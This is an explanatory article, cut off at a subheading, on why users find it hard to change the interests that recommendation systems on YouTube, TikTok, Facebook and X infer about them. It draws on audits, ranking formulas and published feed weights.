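# Why inferred preferences are hard to change on video and advertising platforms

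## What an inferred preference is and what it means to control one

YouTube, TikTok and Facebook each use a recommendation system to choose what to show a person. This software predicts how the user will respond to items from a very large stock of videos, posts or advertisements, and ranks them accordingly. Most users never tell the system what they want, so it estimates their preferences from what they watch, skip and click. A user who finds the estimate wrong or out of date can have trouble correcting it.

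A woman whose relative has had a worrying diagnosis might spend two weeks searching for the symptoms, watching videos about treatment to the end and taking part in a support group. When the scare passes, she would like to see something else, but the videos and the ads for clinics keep coming. Something similar happened to Tate Ryan-Mosley, a technology reporter, when her father had throat cancer. In *When my dad was sick, I started Googling grief*, she describes researching biomarkers and robotic surgery, then grief, and later spending months trying to "untrain" the algorithms that kept serving her content about loss. According to People First Radio's *Escaping from a rabbit hole of online grief*, Instagram, Amazon and Google Discover (Google's feed of recommended articles) showed her content about cancer and bereavement even where she had not looked for it.

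### Signals and inferred interests

The platform's estimate that the woman in the example wants a kind of content or ad is an inferred interest, which means it is based on her behaviour, not on anything she has stated. Some researchers call this an "inferred preference". Most of the evidence for it is implicit signals, which are behaviour that the platform treats as a sign of preference, such as finishing a video or skipping it. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as pressing "Not interested".

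Platforms infer what people enjoy from likes, comments, reshares and time spent. According to a paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, no known platform asks users after every item whether they enjoyed it. TikTok's interface is well suited to such inference because it shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so every video yields a measure of how long the user was willing to watch.

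But one behaviour can have many causes. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the same Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an imagined TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor doesn't fit her idea of one, then lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. The woman reading about the illness may have finished those treatment videos out of dread, but her watch time would look the same if she had another reason.

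### Why unfollowing has no counterpart

In a feed that shows only posts from creators the user follows, she would have an easy remedy. If she had followed an oncologist and a patients' group, she could unfollow both, and their posts would stop.

A purely algorithmic feed has no such list to edit. It shows her the posts that the system predicts she will engage with, whoever made them. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, comes close to this. Her illness videos may have come from dozens of accounts that she never chose. She wants to delete the system's estimate of what she will engage with, but she can't see it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) start from this contrast in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok. They write that where a platform relies heavily on implicit signals, it is less clear what a dissatisfied user should do, or whether it will help. They quote TikTok's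 own advice to people who want to shape their feed, which was to "simply use and enjoy the app".

Real platforms mix the two models. According to Narayanan, YouTube combines subscriptions with algorithmic selection but relies much more on the latter. On X (formerly Twitter), about half of the posts eligible for the For You feed come from sources that the user opted in to see, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper on feed design. Unfollowing has always been imprecise because it removes a source rather than a subject. If a friend posts mostly about holidays and occasionally about chemotherapy, the user can't unfollow only the posts about chemotherapy. The advantage of unfollowing is that the user knows beforehand what it will do.

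Control, or user agency, should mean the ability to change what the system shows in the direction the user intends. Kaplan and colleagues define user agency as a user's ability to influence the content they see. Taken literally, that definition is too broad, because every swipe influences the feed. People who complain of having "poisoned" their YouTube recommendations with a few out-of-character videos did influence what they see, but not in the way they wanted.

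### What the controls act on

A feed control is any button or setting that a platform offers for changing what it recommends or advertises to a user. Such controls differ first of all in how much they reach. From the narrowest to the widest, they act on:

- One item. A YouTube user can mark a recommended video "Not interested" and then give a reason, either that she has already watched it or that she doesn't like it, as YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains. TikTok has a button of the same name, which users reach through the Share menu or by pressing on a video and holding.
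- One channel. "Don't recommend channel" on YouTube applies to everything from one uploader. On TikTok the "not interested" button is supposed to do some of this work as well: Grover and Wang, two product heads at the company, describe it as a way to skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound.
- One topic. In TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025), the company introduced sliders for more than ten broad subjects, such as travel and sports, with the warning that they "won't eliminate any topics entirely". One disease is narrower than subjects of that size, so the woman in the example would probably turn to TikTok's keyword filters, which the company was then extending to 200 words and to synonyms. Facebook's counterpart for advertising is a list of interests that users can switch off one by one.
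- The stored history. YouTube users can remove single videos from their watch history, pause it or delete it. A user who both deletes it and turns it off gets no video recommendations on the home page at all. TikTok offers a reset, a control that clears or sets aside the history behind recommendations so that the system starts learning again. After it, Grover and Wang write, the feed looks as it would to someone who had just signed up, though followed accounts and existing settings stay.
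- The whole profile. This is everything the platform uses to predict what a person wants, including data from outside the app. YouTube, for example, may draw on other activity in a user's Google account. A control at this level would stop profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour, or at least keep its results out of the feed.

The last two are easy to confuse, but a history can stop affecting the feed and still exist. An article from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, quotes a commentator who points out that TikTok's reset deletes nothing from TikTok's servers.

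A control with wider reach also makes the user give up more. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. If the woman in the example sets all of that aside to stop seeing videos about one illness, she also loses the cookery and the language lessons. If she presses "Not interested" on one video instead, she gives up almost nothing, but the system has to work out what she objected to. It might have been the illness, the presenter, or having seen the video before.

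### Four questions to ask of a control

"Does the button work?" runs together several things that can go wrong separately. It helps to ask four narrower questions.

1. Can users find the control? A setting three menus deep may be effective and still help almost nobody.
2. Does it reduce the unwanted content? Here the size of the reduction matters as well as its existence. Kaplan and colleagues caution that an audit can detect a statistically significant change that still falls well short of what users expected. Somebody who presses "Not interested" on a cancer video probably hopes for no more of them, and may see a cut by half as failure.
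3. Does it extend to similar items? The user rejects a video about chemotherapy. The next one concerns hospice care and comes from another channel.
4. Does the effect last? It might fade by itself once the user stops pressing the button, or it might hold until the user watches something on the old topic again. Kaplan and colleagues tested the latter. By relapse they mean a statistically significant return of a rejected topic after the account resumes watching it, compared with an account that goes on objecting.

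That last distinction affects how bad a result looks. If a topic returns after someone deliberately watches ten videos about it, the system may simply have responded to a change of mind. The user has much better grounds for complaint if the topic returns after a single lapse or none at all.

### How researchers test controls

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts and record what the platform shows them. The TikTok study began with users' complaints that the "Not Interested" button did not remember their preferences. Levi Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026) that this was "an empirical question and something that we can measure". Researchers usually build up an interest on each account and then try to remove it. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had each account watch many videos on an assigned topic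 in a "stain phase", then try to get rid of that topic in a "scrub phase". Each account repeated a single method of objecting so that the researchers could compare methods. An audit also needs accounts that do nothing, because feeds change over time anyway and even a brand-new account will see some videos on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues also copied one account's viewing history onto several others, which then behaved differently from the same starting point.

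This is about as good as causal evidence from outside a platform gets, but it is about bots. The TikTok accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything. They showed interest in only one topic, developed no new interest that might have displaced it, and objected more persistently than most people could. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size.

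A field experiment replaces the bots with real volunteers, who have mixed histories. Typically the volunteers install a browser extension that records their recommendations, and the researchers assign them at random to different controls, or to none. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences in recommendations to the controls. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, a study with 37,380 YouTube users and an extension called RegretsReporter, had no random assignment, so the volunteers' reports could document harmful recommendations but could not isolate the effect of a button. Because people choose whether to volunteer, those annoyed with their recommendations are surely more likely to sign up. An extension in a desktop browser also misses whatever the volunteers watch on their phones.

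A single-user case study has a smaller sample than other studies but gives more detail. *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), from the European digital-rights network EDRi, describes one by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Panoptykon followed the Facebook feed of one woman, "Joanna", who had complained about a stream of ads on illness. It analysed more than 2,000 ads over two months and changed her ad settings during that time to see what followed. A study like this can show that a control failed somebody, and it can trace the failure interest by interest, which an average over thousands of people would hide. It can't show how common the failure is. It is also weak evidence of what caused any change in the ads, because advertisers change their campaigns from month to month anyway and the study had no comparable user who left her settings alone.

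Surveys are the natural way to learn whether people find the controls, because bots are told where the buttons are by their programmers. Liu and colleagues noted that researchers knew little about whether users were aware of YouTube's buttons or had confidence in them, and set out to study both alongside the audit. A survey can also record whether people believe a control helped. This matters because people who think a button is useless will stop pressing it. But their belief is poor evidence of what the system did, since few users count how many videos on a topic they saw before and after using the control.

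### Where the claim of weak control comes from

Kaplan and colleagues write that platforms such as YouTube and Facebook have "historically made it difficult for users to adjust inferred preferences". This is one sentence of background in a paper about TikTok, and the three sources they cite for it are uneven.

For YouTube, they cite *Our Recommendation to YouTube*, a 2019 post by Geurkink for Mozilla. Mozilla had written to YouTube that August about recommendations of extreme content, and met with the company about a month later. It made its requests in late September, according to The Next Web (2019), and published them in October with a collection of users' stories. Mozilla wanted YouTube to work with independent researchers and give them data on how often it recommended each video, along with research accounts whose viewing histories they could fill in themselves. It also asked for evidence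 behind YouTube's claims of progress, including its claim to have halved recommendations of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation.

The post hardly supports the claim about YouTube, because it doesn't discuss "Not interested" or any other feed control, and Mozilla called the stories "anecdotes, not rigorous data". It does document that outsiders in 2019 had little means of checking how YouTube's system responded to anything, including objections. The research accounts that Mozilla requested resemble the sock puppets that Liu and colleagues later ran themselves. Their audit tested the buttons directly, so it would have been a more relevant citation whatever the result.

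The Facebook sources are relevant. The Panoptykon Foundation's 2021 case study tested ad controls for one user and found them inadequate. Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University led the foundation's 2023 follow-up, which is the third citation. He also supported the 2021 study and co-wrote the TikTok paper with four others. The Facebook evidence and the general claim therefore come partly from the same researcher, though that is no reason to distrust the findings.

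"Historically" could also mean something stronger, that users once had more control and then lost it. One good audit can show that control is weak, but showing that it has declined would require running the same test at two dates, on the same platform, with the same control and a comparable topic. Kaplan and colleagues say they studied TikTok's algorithm "at a single point in time". The 2019 and 2021 sources can't provide the earlier measurement, because they concern other platforms and, in Mozilla's case, didn't measure control. Platforms also change between studies. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that from January 19, 2022 advertisers could no longer target people by sensitive categories such as health conditions, as The Markup's *Facebook Says It's Dropped "Sensitive" Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) reported. That was a few months after Panoptykon published Joanna's case, so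 anyone who repeated the test afterwards would have been testing a different system.

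## How recommendation systems learn interests and weigh negative feedback

Engineers at YouTube and X have described recommendation systems in which a statistical model turns a user's history into a long list of numbers and uses them to predict what she will do next. An inferred interest is a pattern in those numbers. If she objects to a video, the objection at best becomes one more item in her history. Its effect depends on what the system does at each step between her last video and her next one.

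### From one video to the next

Suppose the woman who researched a relative's illness finishes another video about chemotherapy. The platform logs which video it was, how long she watched and whether she pressed any buttons. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such log is presented to the model. Each item in the history has a yes-or-no mark for a dislike, while a skip appears only as a short viewing time. After two worried weeks, the woman's history contains dozens of illness videos with long viewing times and no dislikes.

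A neural network, which is a program that learns its calculations from examples, condenses this history into a list of numbers, or embedding. Every video has a list of the same length. To measure how well the two lists fit, the system multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues write the probability of recommending video y to a user in state s as

p(y | s) = exp(s · v_y) / Σ exp(s · v_y′)

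where s is the user's list, v_y is the video's list, and the sum runs over every video in the stock. No engineer decides which of these numbers stand for illness. X has gone furthest in this direction. In the documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May, the company states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that its model works out relevance from what the user has liked, replied to and shared.

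Scoring every item carefully would take too long, so a recommendation system first picks candidates. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with one model that picks candidates and another that ranks them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes several candidate algorithms that YouTube ran side by side. One matched the topics of the video the user was watching, another looked up how often people had watched other videos together with that one, and a further model used the user's own history. Together they produced a few hundred candidates. X takes recent posts from the accounts a user follows and also searches everyone else's posts for those whose embeddings are closest to the user's.

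The ranking model then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. In 2016 YouTube aimed to maximise the expected watch time each time it showed a recommendation. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains that ranking by clicks would have favoured deceptive videos that people open and then abandon. The 2019 model also predicted likes and dismissals, so YouTube's ranking included a form of rejection by then.

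Finally the platform sorts the candidates and shows the top ones. It logs what the woman does with them, and the process starts again. Zhao and colleagues point out that a user may watch a video because the system ranked it high, and not because she liked it best. A model that learns from such data becomes biased towards what the current system already recommends. They added a small side network to correct for a video's position in the ranking, but called the general problem an open question. If eight of the ten videos on the woman's screen are about illness, then most of what she watches will probably be about illness too. The log will contain nothing about the cookery videos she would have preferred, because she never saw them.

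### The ranking score

To sort the candidates, the system has to turn several predictions into one number. X's formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ w(a) × P(a)

Here a is an action such as liking a post, P(a) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and w(a) is a weight that the company sets. Liking and sharing have positive weights, while rejections such as "not interested" have negative ones. YouTube's 2019 system used a different formula, which combined its predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand.

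In an example with invented weights, finishing a video counts 1, a like counts 2, and "not interested" counts -10. Video A is about chemotherapy and video B is about baking bread. At first, A scores 0.60 + 0.10 - 0.20 = 0.50, and B scores 0.35 + 0.10 - 0.10 = 0.35.

| | P(finish) | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (bread) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| A (chemotherapy), at first | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
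| A, after she rejects similar videos | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A, after she watches the topic again | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The woman's clicks on "Not interested" raise A's rejection probability from 2 to 5 percent, and A drops below the bread video. Some later watching lowers the probability to 3 percent, below the 3.5 percent at which the two videos would tie, and A returns to the top. Even after her objections, the model put the chance that she would reject A at only one in twenty, and a fall of two percentage points undid their effect on the ranking. The example also makes the button look more effective by holding constant the probability that she finishes A. Watching the topic again would probably raise that probability, and at 0.65 video A would score 0.45.

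Pressing a negative feedback button can change the system's prediction for the next video. The weight on that prediction then determines how much the change affects the video's score, so a press doesn't subtract a fixed number of points. The button can therefore have little effect either because the company set a small weight or because the press hardly changes the prediction, and the user sees the same feed in both cases.

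### What X's published code reveals

X is the only major social network that has made parts of its recommendation algorithm open source, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Outsiders have had to ask other platforms how their algorithms work. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023) lists questions for European regulators to ask platforms, including how TikTok's "not interested" button influences ranking and what weights the systems give to behavioural signals.

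X first released its recommendation code in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the code gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and presented this as good news for users willing to spend some time marking what they didn't want. X published new code in January 2026, but the researchers Engadget consulted found it of little use for understanding the platform. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the working weights followed on August 13.

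The weights have since changed. The August figures below come from the table in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's article. The source for the early December release is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a commentator who goes through each new version of the code.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
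| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | -43.2 | -55.72 |
| Blocking the author | -31.2 | -31.2 |
| Muting the author | -58.8 | -58.8 |
| Report | -234 | -234 |

Mick is right that "not interested" now subtracts more points, but the weight of a like rose by a larger proportion. At equal probabilities, one "not interested" cancelled about 86 likes in August and cancels about 79 now.

The button is less powerful than either ratio suggests. The agency's article cites a comment in the source file saying that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Few people press "not interested", so its predicted probability will usually be tiny, and only a large weight can make it count. With the December weights, a post with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a "not interested" from a viewer loses 0.056 points, which an 8 percent chance of a like offsets. Social Media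 Today notes that the penalty lowers the post only in that viewer's feed.

How far a single press moves the prediction depends on the trained model, so it can't be worked out from the weights alone. X's code offers a way to test this that no other platform does. The May release included a small trained version of X's model, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, the company's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch in August that people could run the ranker themselves. In principle, a researcher could give the model two copies of one user's history, identical except for an objection, and compare the predictions. The result would apply directly to the small, two-layer model, but only by inference to the one that runs the feed. Mick also found that at least one switch in the ranking was missing from the public code.

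X's documentation shows that some controls bypass prediction. Before scoring, filters remove posts from authors the user has blocked or muted and posts containing her muted keywords. "Not interested" has no such filter, only a predicted probability. If the woman mutes the word "chemotherapy", posts containing it are removed before they can be scored, although a post about "chemo" may still get through. If she presses "not interested" instead, a post on the same subject can return whenever its other predictions are good enough.

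### Training a model on dislikes

A negative weight in the ranking score is also limited to reordering the candidates that reach the ranking model. If most of the few hundred candidates concern illness, the model can do little more than choose the least unwelcome ones. Wang and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, saw the problem in the earlier stage that selects candidates. Engineers usually train candidate models to predict positive interactions and often leave dislikes out of the training goal, so later stages have to deal with them.

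Training means adjusting the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a video that a user responded well to, the usual loss is -log p(y | s). It is large when the model gave the video a low probability, so training pushes the probability up. Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" loss for videos that users had rejected, -log(1 - p(y | s)), which is large when the probability is high and so pushes it down. The whole loss is

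L = -Σ r × log p(y | s) - Σ w × log(1 - p(y | s))

with the first sum over welcome videos and the other over rejected ones. The engineers choose r and w, which say how much each example matters in training and have nothing to do with the weights in the ranking score.

The new term keeps the push against rejected videos finite as p, the model's probability of recommending a video, approaches zero. Keeping the old loss and giving rejected videos a negative weight would have been simpler, but log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so training would push ever harder against videos that the model was already very unlikely to recommend.

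The team tested this on a live service with billions of users, described only as a short-form content platform. On its homepage, the new training reduced the rate of dislikes by 2.44 percent compared with a model that ignored dislikes. Repeated dislikes of the same creator, a measure closer to what an annoyed user cares about, fell by 9.60 percent. Two simpler methods had smaller effects on the dislike rate. Deleting disliked videos from the history reduced it by 0.84 percent. Showing the model which videos a user had disliked, without training it to avoid them, reduced it by 0.34 percent, which was not statistically significant. In the service's immersive feed, the new training reduced dislikes by 1.10 percent and repeated dislikes of one creator by 7.10 percent.

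These numbers are small partly because the rest of the system was already handling dislikes, and the experiment measured only what better training of one component added. Lower use of the service probably doesn't explain the drop in dislikes, since the number of viewers fell by only 0.14 percent, while the number of users dismissing recommendations fell by 2.05 percent. The model had not been trained on dismissals, so this looks like a real improvement.

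Wang and colleagues also tested how strongly the model reacts to one dislike, which live statistics can't show. They simulated users who went through 49 recommendations at random. At the fiftieth, the researchers split each one into two copies. Both copies watched the item for a long time, and one also disliked it. The researchers then compared how many of each copy's next recommendations resembled that item.

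A dislike had no effect in the model without dislike signals. When the model received dislikes as information only, similar content became 22.7 percent less common after a dislike. When the team also trained it on dislikes, the reduction was 60.8 percent by content and 64.1 percent by creator. The effect of the same click therefore depends on a choice that engineers make during training and that users cannot see. The set-up also fits the woman with the illness videos, who watches to the end and then objects. But the simulation covered only the candidate model, before any ranking, and only one step ahead.

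### Where an objection can get lost

Together, these documents point to four weaknesses. The engineers describe the mechanism behind each one, but outsiders mostly have to infer how much each matters on a given platform today.

The most obvious problem is that explicit objections are rare. If a viewer watches a hundred videos a day for two weeks and presses "Not interested" five times, her history contains 1,400 viewing times and five objections. Zhao and colleagues write that platforms rely on clicks and watching because asking users directly costs too much at scale, and Wang and colleagues found that skips were far more common than dislikes. Engineers can compensate by giving a rare signal more weight, as X does in its ranking and as Google's team could do with the parameter w. They can also use skips. When Wang and colleagues trained their model on skipped videos, repeated skips of the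 same creator fell by 1.44 percent and their measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40 percent. Training on skips does little for a viewer who dislikes what she watches but doesn't skip it.

An objection can also affect only the item it was made against. According to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, users of Threads, the company's text-based network, won't see a hidden post again, but hiding it only "helps to limit" similar posts. On X, removing the post gains the user almost nothing, because a filter already drops posts they have seen. The button's value therefore depends on how many other posts it affects, which depends on what the system treats as similar. Wang and colleagues counted items as similar if they came from the same creator or the same cluster of content. If a cluster includes chemotherapy but not hospice care, the hospice videos will keep coming after an objection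 to a chemotherapy video. With a cluster as wide as "health", the woman might also lose the exercise videos she enjoys.

Other users' viewing also affects what a person is recommended. YouTube's 2019 system selected candidate videos that people had often watched together with the current one, and one person's objection hardly changes what millions of others watched. Suppose the woman has rejected every cancer video she was shown and then looks up a soup recipe for someone with a poor appetite. Many people who watched that recipe were probably caring for a patient and went on to watch videos about treatment, so treatment videos become candidates again, even though she did nothing that she would recognise as asking for them. The ranking model may still push them down if it has learned enough from her objections. YouTube may no longer use this method, and for TikTok the mechanism is an inference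 from how such systems generally work.

Finally, new behaviour can outweigh the objection. X fetches a user's recent engagement history each time it assembles the feed, and the model that Wang and colleagues used recalculates the user's state from the sequence of her interactions. Neither document includes a guarantee that an old objection will keep its force as she watches more videos. If the feed still contains a few illness videos and she watches one to the end, she supplies the same kind of evidence that built the interest. In the worked example, that was enough to put video A back above the bread. Only tests of live accounts can show how much watching it takes on a real platform, and the TikTok audit is the one that was designed to measure it.

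## What YouTube's feedback buttons do

In 2022 two teams tested YouTube's feedback buttons on live accounts. *Does This Button Work?*, a report for Mozilla by Ricks and McCrosky (2022), found that pressing "Not interested" prevented 11 percent of unwanted recommendations. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, found that pressing it removed 88 percent of an unwanted topic from the homepage. The teams measured different things under very different conditions, and neither made an obvious mistake that would explain the gap. Their results differ much more for "Not interested" than for "Don't recommend channel".

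### Mozilla's field experiment

Mozilla used a new version of RegretsReporter, the browser extension from its earlier study. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video player and every recommendation. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but the extension had randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", an instruction to remove the video from the watch history, or nothing. Mozilla compared the people whose button did nothing to patients who receive a placebo. They rejected videos like everyone else, but YouTube received no feedback from the button, so their feeds showed what it would have recommended without that feedback.

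The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, and they rejected 30,314 in all, or about five each. The other volunteers added no data to the comparison between buttons.

To test whether rejections worked, Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants at Exeter University judged 44,434 pairs, using a written policy that listed what made videos similar, such as shared subject matter or political opinions. In one example Mozilla gives of a bad recommendation, a volunteer rejected a compilation of live webcams from Ukraine and later got a video about dead Russian soldiers.

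There were about 163 million pairs to judge, so Mozilla also trained a language model to estimate similarity. Mozilla found the model impressive but not accurate enough to detect subtle differences between groups, so it compared the buttons using the pairs that people had rated. For most of the rating period, Mozilla chose those pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity rather than at random. The assistants marked 22 percent of the pairs as bad, while the model estimated a rate of about 2.3 percent across all of the placebo group's recommendations.

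Mozilla then worked out how many bad recommendations each button had prevented:

share prevented = 1 - (bad rate with the button / bad rate with the placebo)

By this measure, Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent, removal from the watch history 29 percent, a dislike 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. If the same proportions held for all recommendations, a user in the placebo group would see about 23 similar videos in every thousand. "Not interested" would reduce that to 20 and "Don't recommend channel" to 13. These counts are only illustrative because Mozilla calculated the percentages on "high-risk" pairs.

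The channel button also reduced similar videos from *other* channels more than any other button did. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* offers two possible reasons. People who see less of a channel may click on fewer videos of that kind, which would change the interests YouTube infers for them. Or YouTube may treat pressing the button as a complaint about more than that one channel.

The "Don't recommend channel" button reduced recommendations from rejected channels but didn't stop them. In the placebo group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button lowered this to 0.1 percent, when a user would expect zero. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

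The buttons' effectiveness did not change significantly over time when Mozilla compared recommendations from the first week after a rejection, the first four weeks and the time after that. Bad recommendations became rarer with time in general, perhaps because popular subjects change or because YouTube lowers its estimate of a user's interest in a subject they have stopped watching videos about.

An average like this can hide bad individual cases. Mozilla published the timeline of one volunteer who rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch. The extension removed the video from the volunteer's watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended about forty more medical stories with nearly identical titles, including the cookie dough video. Removing a video from the watch history may be a poor way to object to it, because this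 deletes the evidence that the user watched it without adding any evidence that she disliked it.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube responded that Mozilla's report didn't "take into account how our systems actually work". Its statement, which 9to5Google reprinted, added that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because filtering them out could create echo chambers. According to Mezha.Media, YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said the persistence of similar videos was intentional.

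This objection to the similarity measure is fair. Somebody who rejects one gory video from Ukraine may still want news of the war, and Mozilla would count recommending some of that news as a failure of the button. Mozilla conceded that it isn't clear whether pressing a button once should suppress a whole topic.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the buttons. It doesn't explain why videos from a rejected channel kept appearing, and YouTube tells users in *Manage your recommendations and search results* that they can "make sure" a channel's videos stay out of their recommendations. On the same help page, YouTube advises people who see unwanted recommendations "on a subject" to remove a video on it from their history. It says only that this "may reduce" similar recommendations, but it does present the control as a way to deal with an unwanted topic.

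Tubefilter (2022) also questioned the study because its volunteers were self-selected and Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Self-selection can't explain the differences between the groups, because volunteers were assigned to them at random. Mozilla's competing interest shows mostly in its language, such as calling a 43 percent reduction "meager" when a less hostile author might have called it substantial.

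### The Michigan audit

Liu and colleagues ran their audit over five days in August 2022 with 140 automated accounts, 139 of which finished. They chose four political or religious topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left and the political right. Each account watched up to half an hour of each of 40 videos on one topic, then repeated a single action 40 times. Five accounts tried each action on each topic.

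The researchers recorded the homepage's top ten recommendations before the viewing, after it and after the repeated action. Watching raised the alt-right's share of these recommendations from 2 to 20 percent, antitheism's from 11 to 37, the left's from 6 to 28 and the right's from 9 to 29. No group's topic filled more than half of its recommendations, although the accounts had watched only videos on that topic.

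The table gives each topic's share of the homepage, in percent, before and after the 40 repetitions.

| Repeated action | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the page only | 20 → 22 | 32 → 38 | 20 → 34 | 32 → 42 | +32% |
| "Not interested" | 18 → 0 | 42 → 2 | 28 → 10 | 26 → 2 | -88% |
| Deleting from watch history | 20 → 0 | 32 → 24 | 30 → 0 | 24 → 4 | -77% |
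| "Don't recommend channel" | 28 → 10 | 44 → 22 | 30 → 16 | 36 → 24 | -49% |
| Disliking watched videos | 20 → 4 | 30 → 10 | 24 → 28 | 32 → 16 | -45% |
| Watching neutral news | 12 → 8 | 34 → 22 | 32 → 18 | 26 → 16 | -38% |
| Disliking recommended videos | 20 → 8 | 42 → 14 | 32 → 24 | 26 → 34 | -30% |

The 88 percent is an average of four relative reductions. "Not interested" cut alt-right videos from 18 to 0 percent of recommendations (a 100 percent reduction), antitheist videos from 42 to 2 percent (95 percent), left-wing videos from 28 to 10 percent (64 percent) and right-wing videos from 26 to 2 percent (92 percent). Across all four topics, the twenty accounts had 57 unwanted videos among their 200 recommendations before they started pressing the button and 7 afterwards. The paper's separate breakdown by channel has slightly higher remaining shares, 4 percent for antitheism and 6 percent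 for the right, which would make the average 83 percent.

After enough presses, "Not interested" came very close to filtering entire topics out of the homepage, which is hard to reconcile with YouTube's statement that its controls don't do this.

Deleting videos from the watch history came second, but each account deleted all 40 videos it had watched, which left its history empty. Even then, antitheism still took up 24 percent of the homepage, more than twice its share before any viewing, although YouTube says it bases the homepage mainly on watch history.

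"Don't recommend channel" blocked channels more effectively here than in Mozilla's experiment. Channels that an account had rejected supplied at most 2 percent of its later recommendations. But YouTube kept recommending the topic from channels the account had not yet rejected, and these supplied between 16 and 24 percent of the homepage at the end. YouTube had already been drawing on unfamiliar channels while the accounts were watching. On the political left, 26 percent of recommendations came from channels that the account had never watched and only 2 percent from channels it had.

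A person might have done somewhat better than the automated accounts, because a person would have recognised channels on the topic that the accounts missed. The accounts used the button only on channels from a fixed list, but the researchers later labelled all the recommended channels by hand. An unlisted channel on the topic could therefore count as a failure of the button even though the account had never tried to block it.

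### Recommendations beside a playing video

None of these actions significantly changed the topic's share of the suggestions listed next to a video. Liu and colleagues had each account open the same video on its topic at all three points and recorded the top ten suggestions. After 40 rounds of "Not interested", the share went from 40 to 48 percent for antitheism and stayed at 44 percent for the left.

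This is probably because YouTube chooses what to suggest next mainly from the video now playing. Mozilla also found the buttons slightly less effective in the sidebar than on the homepage and offered a similar explanation.

An earlier audit, Tomlein and colleagues' *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), seems to conflict with this. Its automated accounts watched conspiracy videos and then videos debunking them, and the suggestions beside the playing video improved. But Liu and colleagues point out that the first suggestions were recorded beside a conspiracy video and the later ones beside a debunking video. The change of video may therefore have produced much of the improvement.

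The Michigan test was harsh because the playing video was always about the unwanted topic, but people do end up on such pages. If the woman who researched her relative's illness has cleared her homepage and then opens a video about chemotherapy, she should expect to see more of them alongside it, whichever feedback buttons she has pressed before.

### Why the results differ

The two teams calculated their percentages differently, but this hardly matters. Mozilla compared people who sent feedback with people who sent none, while the Michigan team compared the same accounts before and after they sent feedback. If we instead compare the Michigan accounts' final homepages with those of accounts that only refreshed the page, "Not interested" reduced unwanted recommendations by 90 percent and "Don't recommend channel" reduced them by 47 percent.

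The gap isn't due to chance either, though the samples were small. Each pair of numbers in the table comes from five accounts with ten recommendations apiece, so a single video changes a share by two percentage points. On the accounts that only refreshed the page, the political left's share drifted from 20 to 34 percent, a change not much smaller than its fall from 28 to 10 percent under "Not interested". But drift would not have cut all four topics and left 7 unwanted videos out of 57.

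The sample size is a bigger problem for the ranking of methods. With five accounts, the statistical test that Liu and colleagues used can hardly find a significant change unless all five move in the same direction, so some of the insignificant reductions may well be real. For example, disliking watched videos reduced the share of alt-right videos from 20 to 4 percent, but the change was not significant. Deletion's results also varied by topic. It left 14 unwanted videos out of 53, 12 of them about antitheism, but it did better than "Not interested" on videos about the political left.

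#### One press or forty

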